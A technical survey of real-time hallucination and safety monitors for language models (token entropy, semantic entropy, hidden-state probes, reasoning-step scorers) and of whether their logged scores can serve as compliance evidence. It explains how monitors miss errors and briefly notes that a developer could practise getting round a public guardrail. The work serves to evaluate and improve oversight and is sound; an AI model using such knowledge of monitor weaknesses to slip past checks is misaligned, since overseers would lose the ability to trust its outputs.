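# Real-time hallucination and safety scores for language models, and their use as compliance evidence

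## What is a real-time score, and what could it be evidence of?

A real-time score is a number that software attaches to a language model's text while the model is in use. It usually lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how likely the text is to be false, to lack support in a source document, or to cause harm. We call any component that produces these scores a monitor. Organisations use monitors to hold back or mark doubtful text. Some also keep the scores and present them to a regulator, a customer or their own management as evidence that the system meets a requirement. This second use is harder to justify, because a score can be reason enough to hold back one doubtful answer but prove little about the system that wrote it.

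### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), a paper on a teaching tool for the transformer (the architecture behind most current language models), shows the phrase "Data visualization empowers" as four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the probability of a whole text as a product:

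P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The formula does not distinguish true continuations from false ones, so a correct date and an invented one come from the same calculation. It also shows that any monitor running while the model writes is limited, because the rest of the sentence does not exist yet. For example, the monitor may score "This drug is safe" before the model adds "only in doses below 10 milligrams".

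At each round a monitor can read up to three things. The first is the text so far, which anyone who receives the output can see. The second is the set of next-token probabilities, usually summarized by their entropy, which is low when one token takes nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. If the model has written "The Eiffel Tower opened in" and puts 95% on "1889", entropy is low. If it spreads the probability evenly over thirty years, entropy is high, which suggests the model is guessing. Entropy can also be high because several wordings would express the same fact, so researchers developed semantic entropy, which samples several complete answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures the spread across the groups. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) cite the computation this sampling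 requires as a drawback.

Finally, a score can be computed from the hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer. The model converts the final layer's vector into the next-token probabilities, so the hidden states contain all the information in the probabilities and possibly more. Only someone with access to the running model can read them. A small classifier that takes hidden states as input is called a probe.

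### Scoring during, after and before use

Some monitors run while the model is writing. Obeso and colleagues attach a probe that estimates the probability that each token belongs to a fabricated name, date or citation. The probe does this in the same computation that produces the token, so a program can stop the answer at the first invented court case. *LettucePrevent* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a detector that runs inside the generation loop and is designed for answers based on source documents.

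Other systems score the output in chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets a default of 200 new tokens per check, with 50 tokens carried over from the previous chunk for context. By default, the user receives each chunk before it is checked, so if a check fails, the stream ends with an error after the user has already seen the text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the opposite default for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. Bedrock holds each chunk until the scan finishes, but developers who want speed can switch to a mode that releases text first and blocks only what follows.

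Many products labelled "real-time" wait for the whole response before checking it. HaluGate, a tool from the open-source model-serving project vLLM (2025), compares the answer with the user's question and the source material, and marks unsupported tokens. The project reports that this adds a median of 76 milliseconds, and 162 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, compared with 5 to 30 seconds to generate the answer. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service that takes a text and its source documents and returns a verdict, and recommends the service's faster mode for real-time applications. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a Microsoft blog post, also uses "real-time" for a process in which the service finds an unsupported sentence and has a model rewrite it before the user sees anything. In these cases, "real-time"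 means that the delay is short enough for live use.

A detector can give every token a score without scoring each one as it is generated. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that scores each token but is designed to run on finished responses. Waiting lets the monitor use complete sentences, but the user must either wait too or read unchecked text.

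The same software can be used for testing before deployment. vLLM suggests running benchmark questions through HaluGate to compare how often different models produce unsupported text. Test scores and live scores are different evidence, however. Testers choose the questions and may know the right answers, but real users may ask other things. Live scores cover what users actually asked, but nobody has checked the answers.

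### False, unsupported and unsafe

A factual hallucination is generated content that misstates or invents facts about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Parisian Tiger" hunted to extinction in 1885, an animal that never existed. Unsupported content is text that contradicts the source documents given to the model or contains information they do not. In one of Microsoft's examples, a summary contradicts a medical record by naming the patient as Kevin instead of Jane. A summary that adds an allergy the record never mentions is also unsupported, even though the record does not contradict it. Unsafe content is text in a category of harm that a policy or law forbids, such as working instructions for making a nerve agent.

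One sentence is enough to pull these apart. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a user who supplies a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. The model answers:

"The 2024 Olympics took place in Paris, France."

The sentence is true, harmless and unsupported, so monitors for factual errors and harmful content should let it pass, but a monitor that compares text with sources should flag it. If the model had written "Cape Town", the source monitor would have passed a false statement. An accurate summary of a supplied document on nerve agents would be true and supported, and only the harm monitor might flag it. A low score on one monitor is therefore no evidence about the other two properties. In vLLM's example, a model receives the correct dates for the Eiffel Tower from a database but then gives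 1950, and filters for toxic content miss the error because nothing in the sentence is toxic.

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses the word for both kinds of error, which it calls factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. Bang and colleagues reserve it for text inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and object to using it for content that is merely false. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is wrong but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. They argue that judging truth requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial, while consistency with training data is a fact about the model. But outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, and Bang and colleagues build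 their test questions from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. Whether an answer is true also matters more to anyone relying on it than whether it matches the training data.

Product labels are also unreliable. vLLM uses "extrinsic" hallucination to mean an answer that contradicts its source, which Bang and colleagues call "intrinsic", so a buyer has to ask what a monitor compares the text with.

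### How often a monitor is right

Obeso and colleagues supply a realistic pair of error rates. To train their probes they needed labels showing which names, dates and other specifics in a text were fabricated, and they gave the labelling to a language model with web search. They then tested this labeller on 100 samples of paraphrased Wikipedia text into which they had inserted known errors. It caught 729 of the 904 errors, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Suppose a monitor with nearly the same rates, 80% and 16%, watches 1,000 entities of which 50 are fabricated:

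| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Genuine | 152 | 798 | 950 |
| Total | 192 | 808 | 1,000 |

The threshold is the score above which the monitor flags an item, so it determines the item's column. Prevalence is the share of all items that are bad, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of bad items that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good items that it flags, here 152 of 950, or 16%. Lowering the threshold moves items from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so recall and the false positive rate both rise.

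Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad. In the table it is 40 of 192, about 21%, so roughly four alarms in five are false. Precision is this low, even though the monitor catches 80% of errors, because prevalence, the share of entities that are fabricated, is low. If 500 of the 1,000 entities were fabricated, the same monitor would flag 400 of them along with 80 genuine ones, and precision would be 83%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors can therefore overstate how precise a monitor will be on traffic where errors are rare.

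The other two measures need the scores themselves, not just counts at one threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen good one; 0.5 is chance. The 50 fabricated and 950 genuine entities form 47,500 pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the fabricated entity has the higher score in 42,750 of them. Obeso and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for their best probe on Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. AUC can also show how much worse a detector performs when it scores an answer early. *DRIFT* (2026) reports a detector whose AUC was 4.9 points lower when it could read only the first 5% of an answer than when it could read all of it, on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

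A monitor is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are bad. If the 192 flagged entities in the table had an average score of 0.85, about 163 of them would be fabrications under a calibrated monitor, but the actual number is 40. This monitor's AUC could still be high, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would change the apparent probability that each item is bad without changing the AUC.

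Published figures for monitor performance vary a lot. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, had 54% recall and 59% precision on unsafe items from a set of chatbot conversations. Loki, a tool that checks claims by web search, had 81% recall and 71% precision on non-factual items. Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that such figures depend on both the monitor and the test set. They show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels and the metric work on characters, words, entities or sentences.

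### Three claims a score might support

An organisation that keeps its scores might offer them as proof that a particular output was acceptable, that a control was running, or that the system's error rate is below a stated level. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) separates findings about specific events from statistical properties of behaviour over many cases. Under that distinction, a control running on a given response is an event, and the error rate is a statistical property.

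Someone has to judge an output against the relevant standard to show that it was acceptable. A score only changes the probability that it was. In the table, an entity has a 5% chance of being fabricated before the monitor checks it, about a 1.2% chance if the monitor passes it, and a 21% chance if the monitor flags it. These figures help in deciding what to review, but they can't settle a dispute over one answer. The record also has to contain the information that the judgement depends on. Janssen argues that a log can establish a fact about an event only if it records the legal category of what happened and the relation in question, such as which data came from where. A log can lack both even if it is provably unaltered. Janssen has planned to test this with expert panels but has reported no results, so only argument supports the claim for now. By the same reasoning, a stored score of 0.1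 for "unsupported" means little unless the log also holds the answer and the documents behind it. For a statement such as "the interest rate is 4.5%", the log needs the date too.

Proving that a control was running means proving software integrity, and the evidence for that can be strong. In Jin and colleagues' scheme, the developer runs a guardrail (a check on what a model receives or sends out) inside a protected area of the hardware. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the guardrail's code and signs a document containing it, together with a fingerprint of the user's input and the response. Anyone with the published code can recompute the fingerprints and compare them with those in the document. In simulated attacks, this detected all 10 alterations of the guardrail code, all 100 of the signed document and all 100 of the response. Jin and colleagues still warn against presenting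 the result as proof of safety. The guardrail makes mistakes, and because its code is public, a dishonest developer can practise getting round it.

An ordinary log is much weaker evidence even for this claim. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a program's own programmers decide what it logs, and nothing guarantees that the entries are complete or unaltered. A control can also run on every response but too late, as with NVIDIA's default of releasing each chunk before checking it.

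A claim about the error rate requires either a representative sample of real outputs, checked by something more reliable than the monitor, or good measurements of the monitor's own errors on similar traffic. The share of flagged items is not enough on its own because it can overstate or understate the error rate. The monitor in the table flags 19.2% of entities when 5% are fabricated, so a system that meets a 10% limit would appear to exceed it. A monitor with 40% recall and no false alarms would flag 6% of the output of a system that is wrong 15% of the time, so that system would appear to meet the same limit.

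*Who judges the judges?* (2026) argues for treating compliance as a continuous signal from live use, because an audit done before deployment isn't updated as models, uses and rules change. That criticism is fair, but the paper's proposed framework counts an evaluation as reliable, with no need for human review, when several automated judges give similar scores. Judges that share the same weakness will also give similar scores when they are wrong. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) is more cautious and recommends that auditors have automated alerts checked before treating them as evidence that a system has become less robust. Auditors should probably be just as cautious about the absence of an alert, since 10 of the 50 fabrications in the table raised none.

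## How can a model's own internal signals show that it is making something up?

The signal that needs the least extra computation is the probability of the token the model has just written, which the model calculates anyway. A low probability means that other continuations had a good chance too, which is common when the model has no reliable fact to draw on. Researchers have since tried the spread of the whole probability distribution, the variation in meaning across repeated answers, and probes on the hidden states. In long answers, probes detect fabrications much better than token probabilities do. Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of a closed model, so the main studies of probes used models with public weights, none larger than 70 billion parameters.

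### Token probability and entropy

Let p(tᵢ) be the probability that the model gave to the token at position i, given the question and everything written before it. One common score is token-level perplexity:

PPLᵢ = exp(−log p(tᵢ)) = 1 / p(tᵢ)

A token with a probability of 0.95 has a perplexity of 1.05, and a token with a probability of one in thirty has a perplexity of 30. Perplexity ignores how the model divided the remaining probability. Entropy takes this into account by summing over every token v in the vocabulary:

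Hᵢ = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

In the Eiffel Tower example, if each year is one token, thirty equally likely years give an entropy of log 30, or about 3.4. If the model assigns 95% probability to "1889" and splits the rest equally among ten other years, the entropy is about 0.3. For a name or date of several tokens, Obeso and colleagues use the highest entropy among its tokens.

Entropy scores work well on short answers but less well on long ones full of names and dates. In tests of Llama-3.1-8B, entropy reached an AUC of 0.94 on trivia questions, slightly above the 0.92 of a trained linear probe, but only 0.74 on long answers. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, entropy reached 0.84 on short answers and 0.71 on long ones.

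The drop is not surprising, because most of the uncertainty in a one-word answer is about the fact itself, while a long answer adds uncertainty about wording. A harmless choice of verb may then look as suspicious as an invented date. Errors can also go undetected because, as Badu notes in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), a model can write a wrong name with little uncertainty in its output probabilities. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, the false answer may well be the most probable one.

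### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes differences of wording by measuring the spread of meanings across several sampled answers. In the version that Obeso and colleagues tested, the model answers ten times and GPT-4.1 compares the answers in pairs. Two answers are linked if each one implies the other, and linked answers form a group c. The probability of a group is its share of the answers, and the score is the entropy over groups:

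H = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

Suppose a model is asked ten times where a treaty was signed. If five answers mean Vienna, three mean Prague and two mean Budapest, the score is about 1.03. If all ten mean Vienna, the score is 0, even if one is worded "Vienna" and another "the Austrian capital". Ten different cities would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples.

This method suits a short question with a single answer. To apply it to long text, Obeso and colleagues cut the answer just before each name or date, sampled ten continuations and grouped them. An answer with 40 such entities needs 400 extra continuations and 1,800 pairwise comparisons. A live system would have to hold back each name or date until the model had produced the alternatives and another model had compared them. It would also have to detect when a name or date was about to begin, because it wouldn't have the annotations that supplied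 those positions in the experiment. The delay is large even for whole answers. Badu reports 120.5 milliseconds per token with five samples, compared with 24.1 for the model alone.

For long answers, the extra work of computing semantic entropy improved detection very little. On LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, semantic entropy and plain entropy both had an AUC of 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B. One likely reason is that the text before the cut already determines much of what follows, so the continuations agree with each other whether or not they are true. In mathematics, where the software could compare ten separate final answers, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.79, against 0.69 for plain entropy. But semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have a score of 0.

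In 2024, Jannik Kossen and colleagues proposed the semantic entropy probe, an approximation that requires less computation. They sample answers in advance, on a training set, and then train a small classifier to predict the resulting semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. In use, the classifier needs no resampling. According to Obeso and colleagues, these probes are competitive with the sampling method but somewhat less accurate. Like that method, they give low scores to errors the model makes consistently, because they are trained to predict its inconsistency.

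### Training a probe on fabricated entities

Obeso and colleagues instead trained their own probe to predict whether each name, date, number or citation in an answer was correct. They chose these entities because each has a definite first and last token. A claim such as "she left the firm because of the merger" can span a whole sentence, and nobody can check it until the sentence is complete.

Obeso and colleagues needed many long answers containing fabrications. They took 2,280 prompts from LongFact and wrote a set about ten times larger, LongFact++, which adds biographies, landmark court cases and requests for academic references. Every prompt asked for as many specific details as possible. They then used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to pick out the entities in each answer, search for evidence and label each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information".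 An entity had to be right in its context, so a real judge credited with someone else's ruling counts as an error. They treated entities with either of the last two labels as fabricated, so a genuine but obscure paper can be labelled a fabrication in the training data. Labelling each answer cost about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds.

The probe itself is a single formula. For each token i it computes

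pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The product w·hᵢ multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight and adds the results. Take a hidden state with only two entries, 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score is 0.82. A real hidden state has thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is still trivial next to the work of producing the token. Training adjusts only w and b, so the model writes exactly what it would have written without the probe.

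Training requires a measure of error. The usual one for yes-or-no labels is binary cross-entropy:

BCE(y, p) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for fabricated and 0 for genuine, and the error grows as the score p moves away from the label. Applying this to every token is a problem because the labelled span is often longer than the mistake. Suppose "born in 2002" is labelled as fabricated, but only the final token, "02", is wrong. If the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, those scores are sensible, but the token-by-token error totals about 7.0, nearly all of it from the three harmless tokens.

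Obeso and colleagues therefore add a span-max term, which looks only at the highest score in each span s:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ aᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ for i in s)

For "born in 2002" the second term is only 0.1, because one token scores 0.9. If the date were genuine, that score would produce an error of 2.3, so the probe learns to give every token of a genuine entity a low score. The factor aᵢ is 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere, which stops the many ordinary tokens from dominating. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns from all tokens at first and later concentrates on the most informative token in each span.

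A stronger variant also changes the model through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which inserts small trainable matrices into the layers below the probe so that training can make the hidden states more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUC on LongFact from 0.85 to 0.89. But the matrices also change what the model writes. Without a constraint on those changes, accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%, and GPT-4.1 preferred the altered model's answers to the original's only 35.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

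Obeso and colleagues limit the damage by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. At a medium setting, MMLU accuracy was 71.2%, the preference rate was 52.8% and the AUC barely changed. They recommend this penalty in practice, but most of their experiments use a different, very light one, and the 8B model's preference rate with that setting was 34.4%. Anyone who quotes the LoRA probe's headline figures should check which version of the model those figures describe.

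### How good the labels are

Obeso and colleagues use the labels both to train the probe and to judge whether its answers are correct. In one of several checks on the labels, a person independently searched the web and agreed with them on 84% of 50 spans. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check covered only spans that the labelling model had picked out, so it doesn't measure how many errors that model missed.

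The test with planted errors does measure omissions. The labeller's recall was 80.6% and its false positive rate was 15.8%. It correctly labelled every planted error it selected for checking, but missed the other 175 because it never selected them. In training, such missed errors count as ordinary text, which pushes the probe towards giving fabrications low scores. The extra weight on tokens inside entities reduces this effect. Obeso and colleagues warn that the planted errors were probably easier to find than natural ones, because they came from Wikipedia articles.

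The labeller also sometimes returned entities that were not in the answer, including an investment in Facebook by a firm the text never mentioned. Software discarded any span that did not match the answer word for word. Replacing the labeller with the stronger Claude Opus 4 on 224 test answers raised the measured AUC by about 0.01, so the results do not depend much on which of the two models did the labelling, although both could make the same mistakes.

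### Results on long and short answers

The table below shows the results Obeso and colleagues report for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench contains medical questions, TriviaQA contains short factual questions, and MATH contains math problems. Recall is measured at a threshold that gives a 10% false positive rate.

| Method | LongFact AUC | LongFact recall | HealthBench AUC | TriviaQA AUC | MATH AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
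| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Most of the gain over semantic entropy comes from training a probe on the model's hidden states, since even a plain linear probe, which doesn't change the model, reaches 0.87 on LongFact.

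Obeso and colleagues consider a recall of 72% at a 10% false positive rate insufficient for high-stakes use. If 50 of 1,000 entities were fabricated, such a probe would catch 36 and wrongly flag 95, so about 27% of its flags would be correct. They also point out that the method is in principle weakest on relational errors, where every name is real but the connection between them is false. The labeller sometimes caught these by marking a longer phrase, such as a claim that a named senator's opposition had blocked a treaty.

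Asking a model directly whether it made something up works much worse on long answers than on trivia. Obeso and colleagues showed each model a sentence from its own answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for the task helped only marginally. The hidden states therefore contain information about errors that the models' yes-or-no replies do not reflect.

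In transfer tests, a probe trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of a specialized probe on trivia, while one trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind on long answers, however much data it had. Developers who train on short questions because the labels are cheap should expect weaker detection on long answers. The good results on MATH also came without any training on mathematics.

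Probes also worked on text that other models had written. Across five models, the AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when a probe scored another model's answers instead of its own model's. The probe probably detects a mismatch between the text and what the reading model has learned about the world, since it never sees the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. Probes on larger models did better on text from all the models, which fits this explanation, although their LoRA matrices were also larger. A probe adds almost no computation when it scores its own model's text, but scoring another model's text requires a second model to process every token.

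### What abstaining costs

Obeso and colleagues used the probe to stop answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. If any token scored above 0.5, the program halted the answer and replaced it with an admission that the model did not know. Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of its attempts right. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% of the questions and got 50.4% of those attempts right.

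Out of 1,000 questions, the model gives about 212 correct answers and 549 wrong ones without monitoring, and about 96 correct and 95 wrong with it. The probe removes more than four-fifths of the wrong answers, but it also removes 55% of the correct ones. By the same calculation, the other four models lose between 46% and 71% of their correct answers. Obeso and colleagues call the trade-off impractical for ordinary products, where users expect answers as well as accuracy. It might be acceptable where a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer, though even there about half of the remaining answers would be wrong.

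### Why the first fabricated token is different

The span-max loss assumes that a few tokens carry most of the evidence. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured where in a span those tokens are. They used RAGTruth, a collection of document-based answers in which annotators had marked the unsupported passages. They reran four models (three sizes of Llama 2 and one Mistral model) to recover the next-token probabilities for each answer, and compared marked tokens with unmarked ones, position by position.

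Entropy had an AUC close to 0.8 for the first token of a marked passage, but only slightly above chance (0.5) for later tokens. The median passage was between six and eight tokens long, so entropy was little help in detecting most of the tokens in a typical fabrication.

This happens because each probability depends on the tokens already written. Suppose a model invents a court case called "Harlow v. Pemberton". When it reaches the first name, many surnames are possible, so entropy (how open the next choice is) is high. Once it has written "Harlow v. Pem", the ending "berton" is nearly certain, so entropy is low even though the ending is also invented. Snel and Oh checked that the pattern was specific to fabrications by looking at positions in genuine text, leaving out the start of each answer, where the probabilities behave differently anyway.

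This is consistent with the "born in 2002" example, where the most telling token comes last, because the two studies mark spans differently. The span labeled "born in 2002" starts before the mistake, and its first wrong token is "02". In both cases, the evidence is strongest where the false detail begins.

A monitor that averages entropy over a passage will therefore dilute its best evidence, the first token, with half a dozen uninformative ones. A monitor that reacts to single tokens can miss the first-token signal, which varied a lot between answers, and the entropy of later tokens is unlikely to reveal the unsupported content. Snel and Oh suggest that hidden states might show the positional effect more clearly, but they did not test this. They also treated all types of unsupported content alike, so the effect may be stronger for some types than for others.

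### Scoring a chain of reasoning

Some models write out many intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An error in one step can affect the later ones. For example, a model asked for the birthplace of a film's director might name the wrong director, correctly state that this person was born in Vienna, and answer "Vienna". The statement about the birthplace is true, but the reasoning already went wrong when the model named the director.

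Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use two scores to capture this. The step-level score estimates whether the current sentence introduces an error, and the prefix-level score estimates whether the reasoning up to that point depends on one. In the example, the second sentence should have a low step-level score and a high prefix-level score. Both scores are available at the end of each sentence, before the final answer.

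To compute the step-level score, Lu and colleagues combine the hidden states of the tokens in one sentence and apply a probe to the result. Later tokens count for more because they are computed with more of the sentence in view. The weight rises exponentially, so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. Lu and colleagues compared this method with a running average over everything written so far, which changes less and less with each new sentence. On the three models they tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, their method had AUCs of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.93, which were 0.03 to 0.06 higher than those of the running average.

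The prefix-level probe takes the same hidden-state summary along with the step-level score. Its training puts extra weight on being right at the final step. It also includes a penalty for ignoring an alarm:

Δ = max(0, step score − prefix score)

penalty = Δ² × (step score)²

If the step score jumps to 0.9 while the prefix score stays at 0.3, the penalty is about 0.29. A step score of 0.3 with a prefix score of 0 gives a penalty of only 0.008. There is no penalty when the prefix score is higher than the step score, so one sound sentence does not force the prefix score down. In Lu and colleagues' example trajectories, the prefix score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several corrective steps. This is sensible if the correction might fail, but the monitor can keep raising an alarm about reasoning that the model has already repaired.

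The step-level probe missed most early errors, although early warnings would prevent the most wasted text. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, it caught only about a third of the errors in the first third of a chain, compared with over 80% of those in the last third. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to errors being rarer early on. The AUC was higher for early steps (about 0.89) than for late ones (0.82), so a lower threshold at the start of a chain might catch some of the missed errors.

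The paper reports that its method judges 78% of whole chains correctly, which matches the final-step accuracy for Llama. But about 73% of Llama's final answers in the data were wrong, so a monitor that called every chain wrong would be right nearly as often. The AUC for Llama's final step, 0.73, is a better measure of performance. The method did much better on a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, reaching 88% accuracy and an AUC of 0.92 when slightly under half of the answers were wrong.

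Claude 4.5 labelled the steps, and experts checked a sample. The labelling took into account whether the final answer was correct, so a step's label can reflect information that nobody had when the model wrote the step. This makes scoring steps live harder than it looks.

### TokenHD and the separate reader

TokenHD, a system by Min and colleagues, trains a separate model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score every token of a finished answer, given the question. It doesn't divide the answer into steps, and it can check text from closed models because it doesn't need the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. The cross-model results for probes suggest why this can work, since one model can detect many errors in another model's text without access to that model.

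Most of the effort goes into producing the labels. Four models each read a mathematical solution several times and mark the passages they consider wrong. Another model matches the marked passages to the exact wording of the solution, and the software averages the marks into a score for each token. Because a simple average would give weak labellers as much influence as strong ones, Min and colleagues choose the weights that bring the combined labels closest to those of two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, on a small validation set. This raised the combined labels' F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, from 60 to 78.

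Wrong tokens are rare, so a detector can achieve a low error in training by giving every token a low score. TokenHD counters this by giving more weight to the error on whichever kind of token is rarer. If 5% of the tokens in a solution are wrong, the error on those tokens has a weight of 0.95 and the error on the rest has a weight of 0.05.

On MATH-500, a set of mathematical problems, the smallest version had an F1 of 64 on solutions that contained errors, compared with 55 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than fifty times its size. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the four labellers, scored 71. But small detectors raise more false alarms. On correct solutions to problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the smallest version flagged nearly 11% of the tokens, compared with about 4% for the largest. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference labels for these tests, so the scores measure agreement with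 those two models. Human raters gave the mathematics annotations an average of 4.6 out of 5.

TokenHD is fast because it outputs scores without writing out any analysis, but it still has to wait for the whole answer.

### Other detectors from 2026

Three further designs try to get a better score from hidden states without sampling several answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) changes the input to the probe. It inserts a few trainable vectors into the text that the model processes, usually at the beginning, and trains them together with a linear probe while the model's own weights stay fixed. With five vectors of 4,096 numbers each, training adjusts about 25,000 numbers, while the model has billions. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, PEP reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary linear probe. Both methods were close to chance on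 medical exam questions with the smallest model.

PEP gives one score per answer, computed either after the answer is finished or before the first token. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, the score computed before the first token beat an ordinary probe that used the whole answer. A program could use this early score to send a risky question to a person before the model writes anything. But PEP can't show which part of an answer is wrong, and a score based on the question alone won't change if the model makes an unexpected mistake while answering. The inserted vectors also alter the hidden states that come after them, so a system would probably have to process the question twice to get the model's ordinary answer as well.

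Badu's PoP measures how a token's hidden state changes from one layer to the next. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it computes one minus the cosine of the angle between the two states, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A small network combines these distances with a summary of all the layers and the change since the previous token to produce a score at every token while the model writes. This adds about 0.3 milliseconds of delay per token. In Badu's tests on Llama-3-8B, the score crossed the alarm threshold an average of 1.2 tokens after a factual error began.

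The evidence for PoP's accuracy is thin. Badu reports an AUC of 0.755 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy. Badu held back only 15% of the data for testing. If that means about 123 questions, the difference of 0.014 could easily be due to chance. Badu is also the paper's only author and verified the figures. If the timings hold up, PoP offers accuracy similar to that of semantic entropy in a small fraction of the time.

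Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, tested how much a larger probe gains by reading every layer at once. They had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages, stored the hidden states of up to 96 tokens at all 32 layers, and had a Mistral model judge whether the passage supported each answer. The probes were therefore trained to detect unsupported content, although they never compare the answer with the passage. A probe that averaged all the states had an AUC of 0.74 on held-out questions, and one that extracted patterns within each layer and then across layers had an AUC of 0.86. Scoring an answer took a few milliseconds, while generating it took more than four seconds.

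That probe scores complete answers. Salehmohamed and colleagues argue that the same approach could work during generation, because the model computes its hidden states before it selects the next token. They have not tested whether a partial set of states gives a reliable warning.

| Detector | When a score is available | Test material | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, LoRA probe | At every token | Long factual and medical answers, trivia, mathematics | AUC 0.88 to 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B |
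| Lu and colleagues | After every sentence of reasoning | Questions that need several steps | AUC 0.87 to 0.93 per step |
| Badu, PoP | At every token | Common misconceptions, general questions and dialogue | AUC 0.75 to 0.76 per answer |
| Mrykhin and Malykh, PEP | Before the first token or after the last | Trivia, school mathematics, medical exams | AUC 0.52 to 0.88 after the answer |
| Salehmohamed and colleagues | After the answer | Questions about a supplied passage | AUC 0.86 |
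| Min and colleagues, TokenHD | After the answer | Mathematics, science, finance, code | F1 64 to 69 in mathematics, largest version |

The tests differ too much for the last column to rank the detectors. With TriviaQA questions, for example, an ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.92 on Llama-3.1-8B in the tests by Obeso and colleagues, but only 0.76 on the similarly sized Qwen3-8B in those by Mrykhin and Malykh. The models, training data and labels differed, and Obeso and colleagues also kept only the questions that a model answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times. This removed questions the model answered correctly only some of the time, which are probably the hardest for a detector to score.

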